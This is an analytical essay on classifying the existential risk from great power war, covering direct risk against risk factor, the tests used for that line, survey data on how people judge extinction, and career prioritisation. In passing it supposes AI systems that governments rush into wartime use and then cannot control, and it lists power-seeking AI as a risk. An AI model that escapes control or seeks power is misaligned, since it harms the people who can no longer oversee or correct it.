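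He reported that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it lacked feedback loops, such as new weapons making states more or less afraid of each other. These loops could raise or lower the risk. With Clare's midpoints and his 35% chance of war unchanged, the total risk rises from 1.5% to 1.9% if war is 50% likely when states develop the new weapons and 20% likely when they do not. If the weapons instead deter war, so that the two probabilities are reversed, the risk falls to 1.2%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in Clare's ranges, though a fuller model might include many such loops.

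The experts also pointed out that the model covered only the great powers. A rogue state might build weapons of mass destruction, and a regional crisis might draw in larger states, as one in the Balkans did before World War I. Clare replied that he had excluded other countries mainly for practical reasons and thought most of the risk came from the great powers' dealings with each other. Stefan Schubert, who commented on the post, questioned that focus. He argued that if most of the risk comes from future technology, the countries most likely to develop it matter most, and these might include Britain, France or Israel. Russia's present nuclear arsenal would then matter less than it seems to.

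Clare's total and Ord's tenth cover different things, so although Clare observed that they line up "nicely", their agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. Ord expected ruling out war to help mainly through better cooperation and less weapons building, and much of that benefit would come from lower tension, which Clare left out. Clare's total also seems to include catastrophes that new weapons would cause without any war. Still, both men judged that war adds something like one percentage point to existential risk, rather than ten.

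## Hard cases: where direct risk ends and the risk factor begins

The amount of direct risk from war depends on which harms count as effects of the war itself. Most people would include the famine that follows a nuclear exchange, but not an accident with an AI system that a government rushed into service ten years after a ceasefire. Several of the outcomes that worry researchers fall between these two cases, and whether they count as direct depends on the rule one uses.

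### Four tests

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, observe that a "direct" risk seems to mean one for which somebody can tell a story that ends in extinction after a few steps, presumably three or four at most. A usable line needs a firmer rule than that. There are four obvious candidates:

- Sufficiency: would the war have caused the catastrophe if no other hazard had been present?
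- Cause of death: did the war itself kill people, or did something that has its own place on a list of risks, such as a pathogen?
- Time: did the catastrophe follow soon after the fighting?
- Later decision: did somebody have to make a separate choice, outside the war or after it, for the catastrophe to happen?

All four tests need some interpretation. The sufficiency test requires deciding whether a weapon is a separate hazard, and it seems natural to treat any weapon a state uses in the fighting as part of the war. Nobody can apply the cause-of-death test literally. In the largest nuclear war Lili Xia and colleagues modelled, about fifteen times as many people would run out of food as would die in the explosions, so applying the test means tracing the hunger back to the smoke and the smoke back to the weapons. The time test needs a cut-off, and there is no good reason to prefer five years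 to fifty. The decision test needs a way to tell a separate decision from the thousands of decisions that make up a war.

The table shows how the tests classify four cases.

| Case | Sufficiency | Cause of death | Time | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A losing state releases an engineered pathogen | Direct | Risk factor | Direct | Direct |
| A war kills 99% of people and an unrelated disaster kills the rest decades later | Risk factor | Risk factor | Risk factor | Direct |
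| The victor imposes a permanent tyranny | Risk factor | No answer | Unclear | Depends on the victor's aims |
| An arms race leads to a fatal accident, but no war | Risk factor | Risk factor | No answer | Direct |

### A losing state releases a pathogen

Suppose a government on the verge of defeat releases an engineered pathogen, which spreads around the world and kills everyone within a year. The government used the pathogen as a weapon, so the war was sufficient to cause extinction, and little time passed between the two. The decision to release the pathogen was as much a part of the war as an order to launch missiles. Only the cause-of-death test suggests that the war was a risk factor rather than a direct risk, because a disease killed everyone and lists of risks usually have a separate entry for engineered pandemics.

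Small changes to the story alter these answers. If a stray bomb breaks open a laboratory and the pathogen escapes, no state has used it as a weapon, and it might have leaked in peacetime, so the case for calling the war sufficient is weaker. If an officer of the defeated army releases the same pathogen a year after the surrender, the decision looks separate from the war, even though the disease and the victims are the same.

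The classification also depends on who is held responsible. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) classifies each extinction risk by how it starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. It calls deliberate harm a "conflict risk" if large numbers of people take part and a "malicious risk" if a small group is responsible, and puts the boundary roughly between 100,000 and a million people. A great power war would normally involve more people than that, but a pathogen could be released during one by a single military unit, which the paper gives as an example of a small group. The release could therefore fall into either class.

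### A second disaster finishes the survivors

In the next case, a war leaves 80 million people alive. Forty years later a huge volcanic eruption ruins their harvests, and they all starve. The war did not cause the eruption, and an industrial civilisation would have survived it.

The decision test gives the wrong answer here. Nobody chose the eruption, so no decision separates the war from the extinction, and the test classifies the extinction as a direct effect of the war. But a later hazard can be independent of a war even if nobody chose it.

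The cause-of-death test is ambiguous. The war killed 7.92 billion people and the eruption killed 80 million, so by number of deaths the war was by far the main cause. But extinction depends on what happens to the last people alive, and the eruption killed them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real, much smaller example. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion kept the two aircraft from taxiing on separate routes. The attack was an important part of the explanation, but it would be odd to say that terrorists killed the passengers.

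The comparison becomes less convincing as the number of survivors falls. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a disaster that kills 99.9999% of people. Today that would leave about 8,000, not far above the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction threshold of 5,000. They regard this as technically an indirect risk, because extinction still depends on whether the survivors can recover. But they add that anything so deadly must have had a way of reaching almost everyone, so the analysis of direct risks also applies. A war that kills 99% of people would not need that reach, because it could miss whole countries.

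The sufficiency test depends on what would have happened without the eruption. If the survivors were rebuilding, the war was a risk factor. If they would never have rebuilt industry, the war had already caused an unrecoverable collapse before the eruption killed them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which a conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war, civilisation never recovers, and a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided eventually kills everyone. They classify this scenario by origin as a conflict and by final stage as the loss of a vital capability.

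Nobody could check which kind of war it had been, because the eruption would destroy the only evidence. A forecaster can still divide the risk between the two. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a war, a 10% chance that the survivors would never rebuild, and a 2% chance that a second disaster would kill them during an otherwise successful recovery. The direct risk is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. The risk from the second disaster is 1% × 90% × 2%, or about 0.02%. With these figures, most of the danger comes from the failure to recover, and the classification is in doubt for only a small part of the total.

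### The victor imposes a permanent tyranny

Winning a world war might give one government control of the planet, but it would not make that control permanent. Five of the victorious Allies became permanent members of the UN Security Council after World War II and still hold those seats, which shows that a victory can shape the world for decades, but this is far from lock-in. Dictatorships have also had trouble with succession, which they all face because every dictator eventually dies.

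Stephen Clare's 2022 model, published under the name poppinfresh, lists technologies that might remove these limits. Better surveillance could help a regime find dissenters early. Genetic engineering might make a population docile or extend leaders' lives, and AI leaders would not die. A state could develop any of these without fighting a war, so under the sufficiency test the war is a risk factor. The war gives a government a chance to rule the world, and the technology might let it keep that power.

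The cause-of-death test gives no answer, because nobody has to die after the surrender. The result of the time test depends on which event we time. The victor could take power on the day the war ends, but its rule might not become permanent until decades later, when the last realistic chance of overthrowing it disappears.

The answer to the decision test depends on why the victor fought. A government that became tyrannical after fighting in self-defence made a separate choice to do so, whereas one that started the war in order to rule the world forever had made that choice before the war began. There is a case for calling the outcome direct in the second situation, since it was the purpose of the war. But a regime lasts only if people keep enforcing it, and those who do so in later generations would be making their own decisions.

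A war that ends in tyranny is not an extinction-level conflict, whatever the victor intended. Clare's 2023 range for direct damage includes such wars, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate of extinction-level conflict.

### An arms race leads to a fatal accident

Two rival states never fight, but each secretly develops pathogens because it suspects the other of doing so. One of the pathogens escapes from a laboratory and kills everyone. This does not count as direct risk from war because there was no war.

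The time and decision tests don't work here because both presuppose a war. The time test has no end of fighting from which to measure the delay. The decision test classifies the extinction as the direct effect of a war that never took place, because nobody chose to release the pathogen. Before using either test, one has to check whether there was a war.

The risk factor in this case is international tension. poppinfresh quotes the security analyst Richard Danzig on how military planners reason: "If they might be doing X, we must do X". Fear that a rival has a dangerous programme can be enough to make a country start its own, even if the rival has none.

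The case changes if the accident starts a war. Suppose a nuclear state launches its missiles because a faulty warning system indicates an incoming attack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the resulting war as an accident by origin, although it would kill people in the same way as a planned war. Classifying risks by origin might therefore put two otherwise identical nuclear wars in different categories.

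Of the four tests, sufficiency fits the idea of direct risk best. It counts a pathogen that a state uses as a weapon, leaves out the volcano, and needs no arbitrary time limit. But it relies on judging what would have happened otherwise, such as whether 80 million survivors would have rebuilt, and nobody can judge that with much confidence.

### What is left when other risks have their own entries

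Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours ran into the classification problem while discussing Clare and Martin's 2022 essay on how large wars could become. She had objected that a war would probably stop before it killed everyone. In the comments, she explained that she had only been asking how much existential risk from conflict remained after setting aside AI, biological and nuclear risks, which 80,000 Hours covered in separate profiles. She accepted that readers could not be expected to know this.

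Her objection is much stronger against the narrower risk, since a ceasefire can end a conventional war but not an epidemic. The narrower risk may also be very small. Clare's lower estimate is 0.025%, and only 0.01% remains after setting aside nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI.

Clare replied that the separation would be hard to make. Efforts to keep the peace, such as improving relations between the United States and China, would seem to reduce the risks from both conventional war and war with weapons of mass destruction or autonomous weapons.

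This is a good reason not to judge peace-making by the conventional risk alone, but it does not show that the risks are inseparable. Giving up smoking reduces the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, but doctors still record them as different causes of death. Koehler's question makes sense for an organisation that wants to avoid counting the same deaths on several pages of its website. But it would be a mistake to treat the answer, 0.01% in this example, as the amount of risk that peace could remove.

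Koehler also suggested that AI used as a weapon might belong with great power conflict after all, because the AI profile did not discuss it much. If the people who study AI and the people who study war each assume that the other group covers military uses of AI, both can overlook the risk.

### A ledger that counts each catastrophe once

An illustrative ledger shows how large these errors could be. Suppose, as in the worked example of attributable risk, that the total existential risk over a century is 16.65% and would be 15% if great power war were impossible. War then accounts for 1.65 percentage points, of which 0.3 come from direct destruction, including famine, 0.5 from pathogens that states use in war, and 0.85 from AI systems that governments rush into use in wartime and then cannot control. The other figures are also invented, although those for pathogens and AI are close to Toby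 Ord's estimates.

| What kills people or ends their prospects | Because of war | Without war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct destruction in war | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.50 | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| AI | 0.85 | 9.15 | 10.00 |
| Everything else | 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Total | 1.65 | 15.00 | 16.65 |

Classifying catastrophes by what kills people means using the last column, which gives war 0.3 points, pathogens 3.3 and AI 10. Classifying them by origin moves everything in the "Because of war" column to war, which raises war to 1.65 points and lowers pathogens to 2.8 and AI to 9.15. The total is 16.65 either way, because both methods count every catastrophe once.

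The error comes from mixing them. If a list gives war its 1.65 points and pathogens and AI their full 3.3 and 10, the total comes to 18. This is 1.35 points too high because the risks from wartime pathogens and rushed AI systems are counted twice, once under war and again under the hazard that directly causes the deaths. Koehler's remark about AI weapons points to the opposite error. If the war row contains only direct destruction and the other rows contain only what would happen without war, the total is 15.3, which omits those 1.35 points entirely.

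Double counting makes the total only about 8% too high, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate of existential risk. The choice of filing rule matters far more for the war row, which is five and a half times as large when risks are filed by origin as when they are filed by what kills people, so two researchers could agree on every number in the ledger and still publish figures for war that seem to contradict each other.

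The sufficiency test gives a third figure for the direct risk, 0.8 points (0.3 + 0.5), because a pathogen that a state uses as a weapon counts as part of the war. The rushed AI systems stay in the AI row because a system that nobody can stop is dangerous with or without a war. If a state had used some of them as weapons against its enemy, part of the 0.85 would also move to the war row.

Another difficulty with filing deaths by origin is deciding how far back to trace the causes. If a drought caused the war and the war led to the release of the pathogen, one could file the deaths under climate change. If a corrupt government had left the country unprepared for the drought, one could file them under bad government. Each step back is as legitimate as the last, so anyone filing by origin has to specify which kinds of origin count.

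### Whether to draw the line at all

Some researchers think that the trouble with cases like these lies in the two categories themselves. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that the study of existential risk has concentrated on disasters with a single origin and a concrete path to extinction. They propose borrowing a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

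A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is where the two meet. Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions cannot withstand the shock.

If risk multiplies like this, it makes little sense to ask how much of it belongs to the hazard. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, no particular share of the 24 belongs to the 3; we can only say how much the product would fall if the 3 were smaller. Similarly, we can ask how much safer the world would be without war, but there may be no fact about how much of an extinction a war caused by itself.

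The research on nuclear famine supports this. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, 47 million tonnes of soot could leave either billions of people or nobody without food, depending on how the survivors shared and used their crops. So whether a war passes even the sufficiency test depends partly on the world in which it happens.

Societies also create some of their vulnerabilities on purpose. Liu and colleagues give the example of nuclear forces kept ready to launch as soon as they receive a warning, even though warning systems can fail. States accept some risk of an accidental war because they believe readiness deters an attack. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. In an accidental war of this kind, the missiles would be the hazard and the launch policy would be the vulnerability, and the same governments would have created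 both.

Cremer and Kemp object more broadly to Ord's division between direct risks and risk factors. They argue that nobody understands human society or the Earth well enough to make "such neat, surgical distinctions", because hazards interact and failures in one system set off failures in others. In one of their examples, which is a fifth hard case, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, masking the warming from rising greenhouse gases. A nuclear war then destroys the equipment, the particles fall out of the air, and the masked warming arrives quickly. The war, the spraying and the greenhouse gases are all necessary for this catastrophe, and an analyst who studied each separately could miss it.

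They also think the division distorts research. They argue that AI gets priority as a direct risk because people can tell a more complete-sounding story about how it might kill everyone, even though that story depends on systems that did not exist at the time of writing. Climate change, they say, gets less attention despite far better data. Instead of asking whether something is an existential risk, they would ask how much an event or process raises the chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes.

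That is a better question, but Ord already asks something close to it, since his measure of a risk factor is also a way of estimating how much the factor contributes to total risk. Cremer and Kemp describe his risk factors as things that amplify existential risk without directly causing it, but his definition allows a factor to do both. Their criticism is stronger when applied to how people use the labels, such as treating a risk as more important because it is direct.

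*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead describes each scenario by the vital system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and volcanic super-eruptions start very differently, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ways to produce food without much sunlight would help against all of them, and anyone who studied the three separately might undervalue this.

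This scheme still gives conflict two roles. Nuclear war is one of the scenarios, and unresolved political conflicts are among the reasons for failing to prevent catastrophes, because they undermine international cooperation. This is much the same as the distinction between war as a direct risk and war as a risk factor, although Avin and colleagues arrived at it differently. The scheme is also hard to use in full. Avin and colleagues left the reasons for failure out of their main table because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. For instance, a natural pandemic that spread because animal disease surveillance was underfunded would need a different entry from one that escaped from a laboratory.

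### Why a rough division can still be useful

The critics still allow a rough line between direct risks and risk factors. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards would be enough on their own to cause extinction. Their clearest example is a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, since no amount of social resilience would help. Cremer and Kemp say that research on hazards should continue, and that analysts can make their work more objective by defining terms precisely and stating their assumptions.

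A division can also have blurred edges and still help people decide what to do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries between their own categories are not sharp. They chose the categories because each corresponds to a different way of stopping a catastrophe. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it becomes global, or make sure that some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then:

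*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 20%, 10% and 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves that probability.

Under the formula, a war can raise the probability of extinction without killing many people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a regional war could make countries less willing to cooperate and so weaken many defences, even if it never spread. If it made each of the three failures a quarter more likely, raising their probabilities to 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, the probability of extinction would almost double, to about 0.2%. Someone who looked only at the war's death toll, or at only one of the defences, would miss this increase.

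The formula is also a simplification, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that they have not modelled interactions between different defences. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. The researchers keep the structure simple and say what it leaves out. This is probably more useful than a complete map of the connections, which nobody has, for deciding whether to spend money on diplomacy or on vaccines.

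The line between direct risk and risk factor can work in the same way if its users state their rule. For the ledger, the rule might be that the war row includes the effects of every weapon a state uses in the fighting, peacetime accidents go elsewhere, and no catastrophe appears in two rows. The war row would then be 0.8 points. Publishing the 0.5 points for wartime pathogens and the 0.85 for rushed AI separately, as the ledger does, would also help. A reader who prefers to classify risks by what kills people could subtract the 0.5 and get 0.3, and one who prefers to classify them by origin could add the 0.85 and get 1.65.

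## How the classification changes priorities

A government with a fixed budget could spend it on making nuclear war less likely, storing food in case one happens, or securing laboratories that a war might put at risk. The best option depends partly on whether war threatens humanity's future directly or through other hazards, and also on how much worse human extinction would be than the deaths of nearly everyone alive.

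### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised that question at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The profile *Derek Parfit* lists the three outcomes he compared: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. Everyone agrees on their order, so Parfit asked where the larger difference lies. He thought it was between the two wars, though he expected most people to say it was between peace and the war that kills 99%.

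If only deaths counted, the majority would be right. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the survivors adds only 80 million. The answer changes if we also count the people who would otherwise have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

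Parfit's conclusion also requires that the survivors would probably recover. Suppose they recover with probability *r*, and humanity's future is worth *V*. Leaving the deaths aside, the war that kills 99% causes an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*V*, and killing the survivors adds a loss of *rV*. If *r* is 90%, killing the survivors adds nine times the loss the war caused. If *r* is 50%, the two losses are equal. If *r* is 10%, the war causes nine-tenths of the total loss even though 80 million people survive it. Anyone who minds extinction because it ends humanity's future should therefore mind unrecoverable collapse almost as much.

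### How people judge it

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction in a series of surveys that asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible, and saw no reason to specify a nuclear war. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

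Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A further version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived. In the most optimistic version, humanity would recover and live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who thought that going from 80% to 100% made the greater difference.

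| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to think about it. The evidence from the sterility version is weaker because its effect in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance.

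The version with the happy future had the largest effect, but it also removed the main uncertainties about a real war. Participants were told that the survivors would recover and that their descendants would flourish. Someone who doubts either could give a different answer about an actual war without being inconsistent.

The answers from people focused on existential risk show that this judgement is associated with commitment to the cause, but they don't show which came first, and only 28 of these people answered the plain version of the question. Using 80% instead of Parfit's 99% probably matters too. Killing the last fifth of humanity causes a quarter as many deaths as killing the other four-fifths, whereas killing the last 1% in Parfit's version causes only a ninety-ninth as many as killing the other 99%. People who judge by deaths would find the choice even easier in his version.

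In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about 70% of participants in both the United States and China said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. But Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth in importance among eight social issues, below law and order and above transport.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how people prioritised preventing extinction against healthcare or education. Moving a war from one category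 to the other may therefore have little effect on what the public wants governments to do.

### Views on which the line matters less

Some moral views give no weight to people who would never exist. On these views, killing the last 80 million people is terrible only because 80 million people die. Suppose a government can either cut the chance of a war that kills two billion people by one percentage point, or cut the chance of a war that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. The first option saves 20 million lives in expectation and the second saves eight million. Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the first, while someone who accepts Parfit's reasoning should usually choose the second.

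Coleman and colleagues also mention theories on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. By that standard, a war followed by decades of famine could be worse than one that killed everybody at once.

The largest wars still matter under these views. If a war killing eight billion people is a third as likely as one killing 800 million, as 80,000 Hours guesses, it still accounts for more than three times as many expected deaths. The case for preventing nuclear war doesn't depend on that guess. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war strongly justify preventing it, even though it is unclear whether it could cause extinction. He adds that a civilisation that avoids such disasters would have more resources and be better able to coordinate when facing a threat of extinction.

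### What each classification recommends

If most of the existential risk from war is direct, the wars that matter most are the few that could kill nearly everyone or prevent a recovery. The priorities would be to keep arsenals small, stop wars from escalating and make sure survivors can eat. 80,000 Hours recommends work on international agreements about weapons of mass destruction, safeguards against false alarms, and hotlines between governments. Thomas Schelling's research on crises helped motivate the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

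Preparing to feed survivors takes more than stocking one safe country. *No Place to Hide* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other catastrophes, and finds that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of cases, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. Being able to produce enough food locally is one of the most common advantages.

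If war is mainly a risk factor, a war's death toll is a poor guide to its importance. A border war that kills a few thousand soldiers could end cooperation on AI or pandemics for a generation. One way to lower this risk is to reduce international tension generally. People can do this by becoming experts on a dangerous relationship, such as the one between the United States and China, or by organising talks between private citizens of rival countries, known as Track II diplomacy. 80,000 Hours credits such talks with contributing to the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences.

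The other approach is to take the tension as given and protect whatever it endangers. For example, a state that fears defeat might release an engineered pathogen. Diplomats could try to prevent the war, while biosecurity experts could try to restrict access to the pathogen. 80,000 Hours notes that controlling pathogens doesn't reduce the other dangers of war, but that there are more concrete proposals for controlling pathogens than for preventing war.

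Preventing war makes sense on either classification, because it avoids both the direct and the indirect damage. The classification matters more when choosing among other measures. A grain reserve could help people survive a nuclear winter, but protecting them from an AI system that a government had rushed into service would take different measures, such as better testing.

### Prevention, response and resilience

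Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the ways of stopping a catastrophe into prevention, response and resilience. To choose among measures against a particular risk, they recommend asking which of the three probabilities in their formula people can halve the most times with the resources available.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a nuclear war between great powers, a 50% chance that it becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that this catastrophe causes extinction. The probability of extinction is then 0.1%. Food reserves that cut the 1% to 0.5% would halve that probability. Diplomacy that cut the chance of war by the same half a percentage point, to 19.5%, would reduce it by only a fortieth. But the comparison could favour diplomacy if a treaty could halve the chance of war for the same money as the reserves.

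Response is difficult in a nuclear war because a few people can set off enormous destruction through a chain of command. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage. Leverage leaves few opportunities to intervene, but blocking a single step can prevent most of the damage. A conventional war usually grows through many separate decisions, and somebody could choose differently at each one. An epidemic grows without anyone deciding to continue it, so an early response matters even more.

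The best way to prevent a war depends on how it would start. Reliable warning systems reduce the chance of a war that begins with a false alarm, but are less useful against a government that wants to fight. For deliberate wars, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend building institutions and habits of cooperation. The best form of resilience also depends on how the war would threaten survivors. Self-sufficient shelters could protect people from both a pathogen and a nuclear winter, though one researcher cited by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thinks new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

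Their scheme also suggests dealing with war as a risk factor by stopping it from weakening defences against other hazards. In the earlier example, a regional war made each of the three failures a quarter more likely and raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to about 0.2%. If health agencies in the rival countries kept sharing data on outbreaks throughout the war, so that the chance of a failed response did not rise, the probability would be about 0.16%. Protecting that one defence would remove about two-fifths of the risk the war added, without preventing the war or making any pathogen less deadly.

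The first money spent on any one defence tends to achieve the most, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that a large budget is best split among all three defences. They leave open whether an additional dollar does more good spent on specific risks or on underlying risk factors.

### Peace or a specific hazard

In its profile of great power conflict, 80,000 Hours attempts a rough answer for people choosing a career. Reducing the chance of conflict would reduce all five risks that make up its lower estimate for war, from conventional war to future technologies. But the profile guesses that this is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. The relative value of peace work is then:

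number of risks reduced ÷ how many times harder it is = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

By this calculation, working on a specific hazard does about twice as much good as working for peace. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should usually choose a specific hazard unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at working for peace, but warns that the calculation could easily be wrong.

The table shows how the relative value of peace work changes with both numbers. A value above 1 favours peace.

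| Risks reduced | 5 times harder | 10 times harder | 20 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both inputs are weak. The profile does not explain where the factor of ten comes from, and "at least" means the true figure could be much higher. The count of five risks depends on how one divides the list. Without any change in the risks themselves, splitting "future technologies" into three technologies would give seven risks and raise the value of peace work from 0.5 to 0.7.

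Counting risks also treats them as equal in size, so it is better to compare how much risk each kind of work could remove. Let *W* be the existential risk attributable to war, *H* the total risk from a specific hazard, and *k* how many times harder it is to cut the chance of war by a given proportion than to cut the hazard by the same proportion. The value of peace work relative to work on the hazard is then *W* ÷ (*k* × *H*).

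Toby Ord's estimates can serve as trial numbers. *W* is a tenth of his estimate of total existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. The table keeps *k* at 10.

| Specific hazard | Ord's estimate of the risk | Value of specific work compared with peace work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 60 times as good |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 20 times as good |
| Nuclear war | about 0.1% | 0.6 times as good |

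The original answer of "twice as good" averaged very different cases. On these figures, somebody choosing where to work should strongly prefer AI safety to peace, but slightly prefer peace to nuclear security. Even if preventing war were no harder than reducing AI risk, work on AI would still be six times as good, because Ord's estimate for AI is six times as large as all the risk he attributes to war.

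These figures are illustrations, since Ord's estimates are rough and *k* probably differs between hazards. Reducing the risk from AI might also be very hard. But the formula shows how a classification error could distort priorities. Anyone who took *W* from a list that counted only war's direct destruction, which was 0.3 of the 1.65 points in the ledger, would undervalue peace work by a factor of 5.5.

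A person's abilities could still outweigh much of this. In the guidance with its list of problems, 80,000 Hours says someone might have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better. An experienced diplomat who speaks Mandarin should probably not retrain as a machine learning engineer based only on the ratio in the table.

### How many people already work on each

80,000 Hours favours specific hazards partly because many people already work on preventing war. Its profile assumes that 250,000 US government employees work on issues broadly related to great power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the most relevant questions, equivalent to 12,500 people. Applying the same percentage to 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities adds 500, for a total of about 13,000. Including other countries could double or triple this. For comparison, the profile cites an earlier estimate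 of 400 people working on existential risks from AI.

If each doubling of the workforce achieves about the same amount, one more person would achieve roughly 32 times as much on AI as on war. But the figure of 400 is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them under human control), which would lower the ratio to about 13. The organisation's list of problems counts everyone working to reduce the risks from AI, a broader category of fewer than 10,000 people, and at 10,000 the advantage would almost disappear.

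The number of people working to prevent war is just as uncertain, and who counts depends on how one classifies war. If war is mainly a direct danger, only the few people trying to prevent the worst outcomes count, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the 13,000 people in its estimate are not doing this. If war is mainly a risk factor, ordinary diplomacy counts too, because preventing even a moderate war helps preserve cooperation, and the field can look crowded rather than neglected.

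The guess that peace work is ten times harder may partly reflect how many people already do it, since a crowded field has fewer easy opportunities left. Multiplying that guess by the difference in workforce would risk counting the same disadvantage twice.

### When deterrence helps and when it harms

Some policies, such as nuclear deterrence, reduce one kind of risk from war and increase another. According to 80,000 Hours, some researchers argue that large nuclear arsenals have made major wars less likely, because both sides expect to be destroyed, but smaller wars more likely, because they seem safer to fight. The major wars that do happen could be far worse.

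Suppose, using invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons there is a 50% chance of a great power war this century, and a 0.001% chance that such a war directly causes an existential catastrophe. Nuclear deterrence makes war ten times less likely, but makes each war a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe directly. Any great power war also adds 3 percentage points of existential risk through other hazards.

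| What the calculation includes | Risk without deterrence | Risk with deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk only | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| Direct risk and the effect of war on other hazards | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| Both of these, plus 2 points from the tension that deterrence creates | 1.5% | 2.2% |

If we count only direct risk, deterrence makes the world ten times more dangerous. It looks very good once we include the harm that wars do through other hazards, because it prevents most of those wars. But the constant threat of destruction also creates tension, which can do harm even without a war. If that tension adds more than about 1.35 percentage points of existential risk, deterrence is harmful overall.

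Smaller wars barely matter to someone interested only in direct risk. But if deterrence makes regional wars more common, it protects cooperation less than it appears to.

The moral question about future people also matters here. During the Cold War, people often discussed nuclear deterrence by asking whether it would be better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under Soviet rule or die in a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) argued that this comparison was too narrow because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

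Considering future generations does not automatically weaken the case for nuclear deterrence. If disarmament would allow a hostile state to impose a permanent worldwide tyranny, it would replace some risk of extinction with a risk of lock-in. Comparing those risks would require estimating how likely the tyranny was, how long it would last, and how many people a nuclear war would kill.

### Where war ranks now

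In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict because nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars. It also replaced several separate categories with a more unified ranking and gave more attention to problems that advanced AI might cause.

When Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January, great power conflict ranked fifth of nine, below AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, and a group of emerging challenges that mostly concern AI. The order was the same in March 2026, when 80,000 Hours explained that it included great power conflict because it could kill billions of people and because rivalry between great powers speeds up dangerous arms races. The entry therefore covers both the direct harm of war and the harm that rivalry causes without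 a war.

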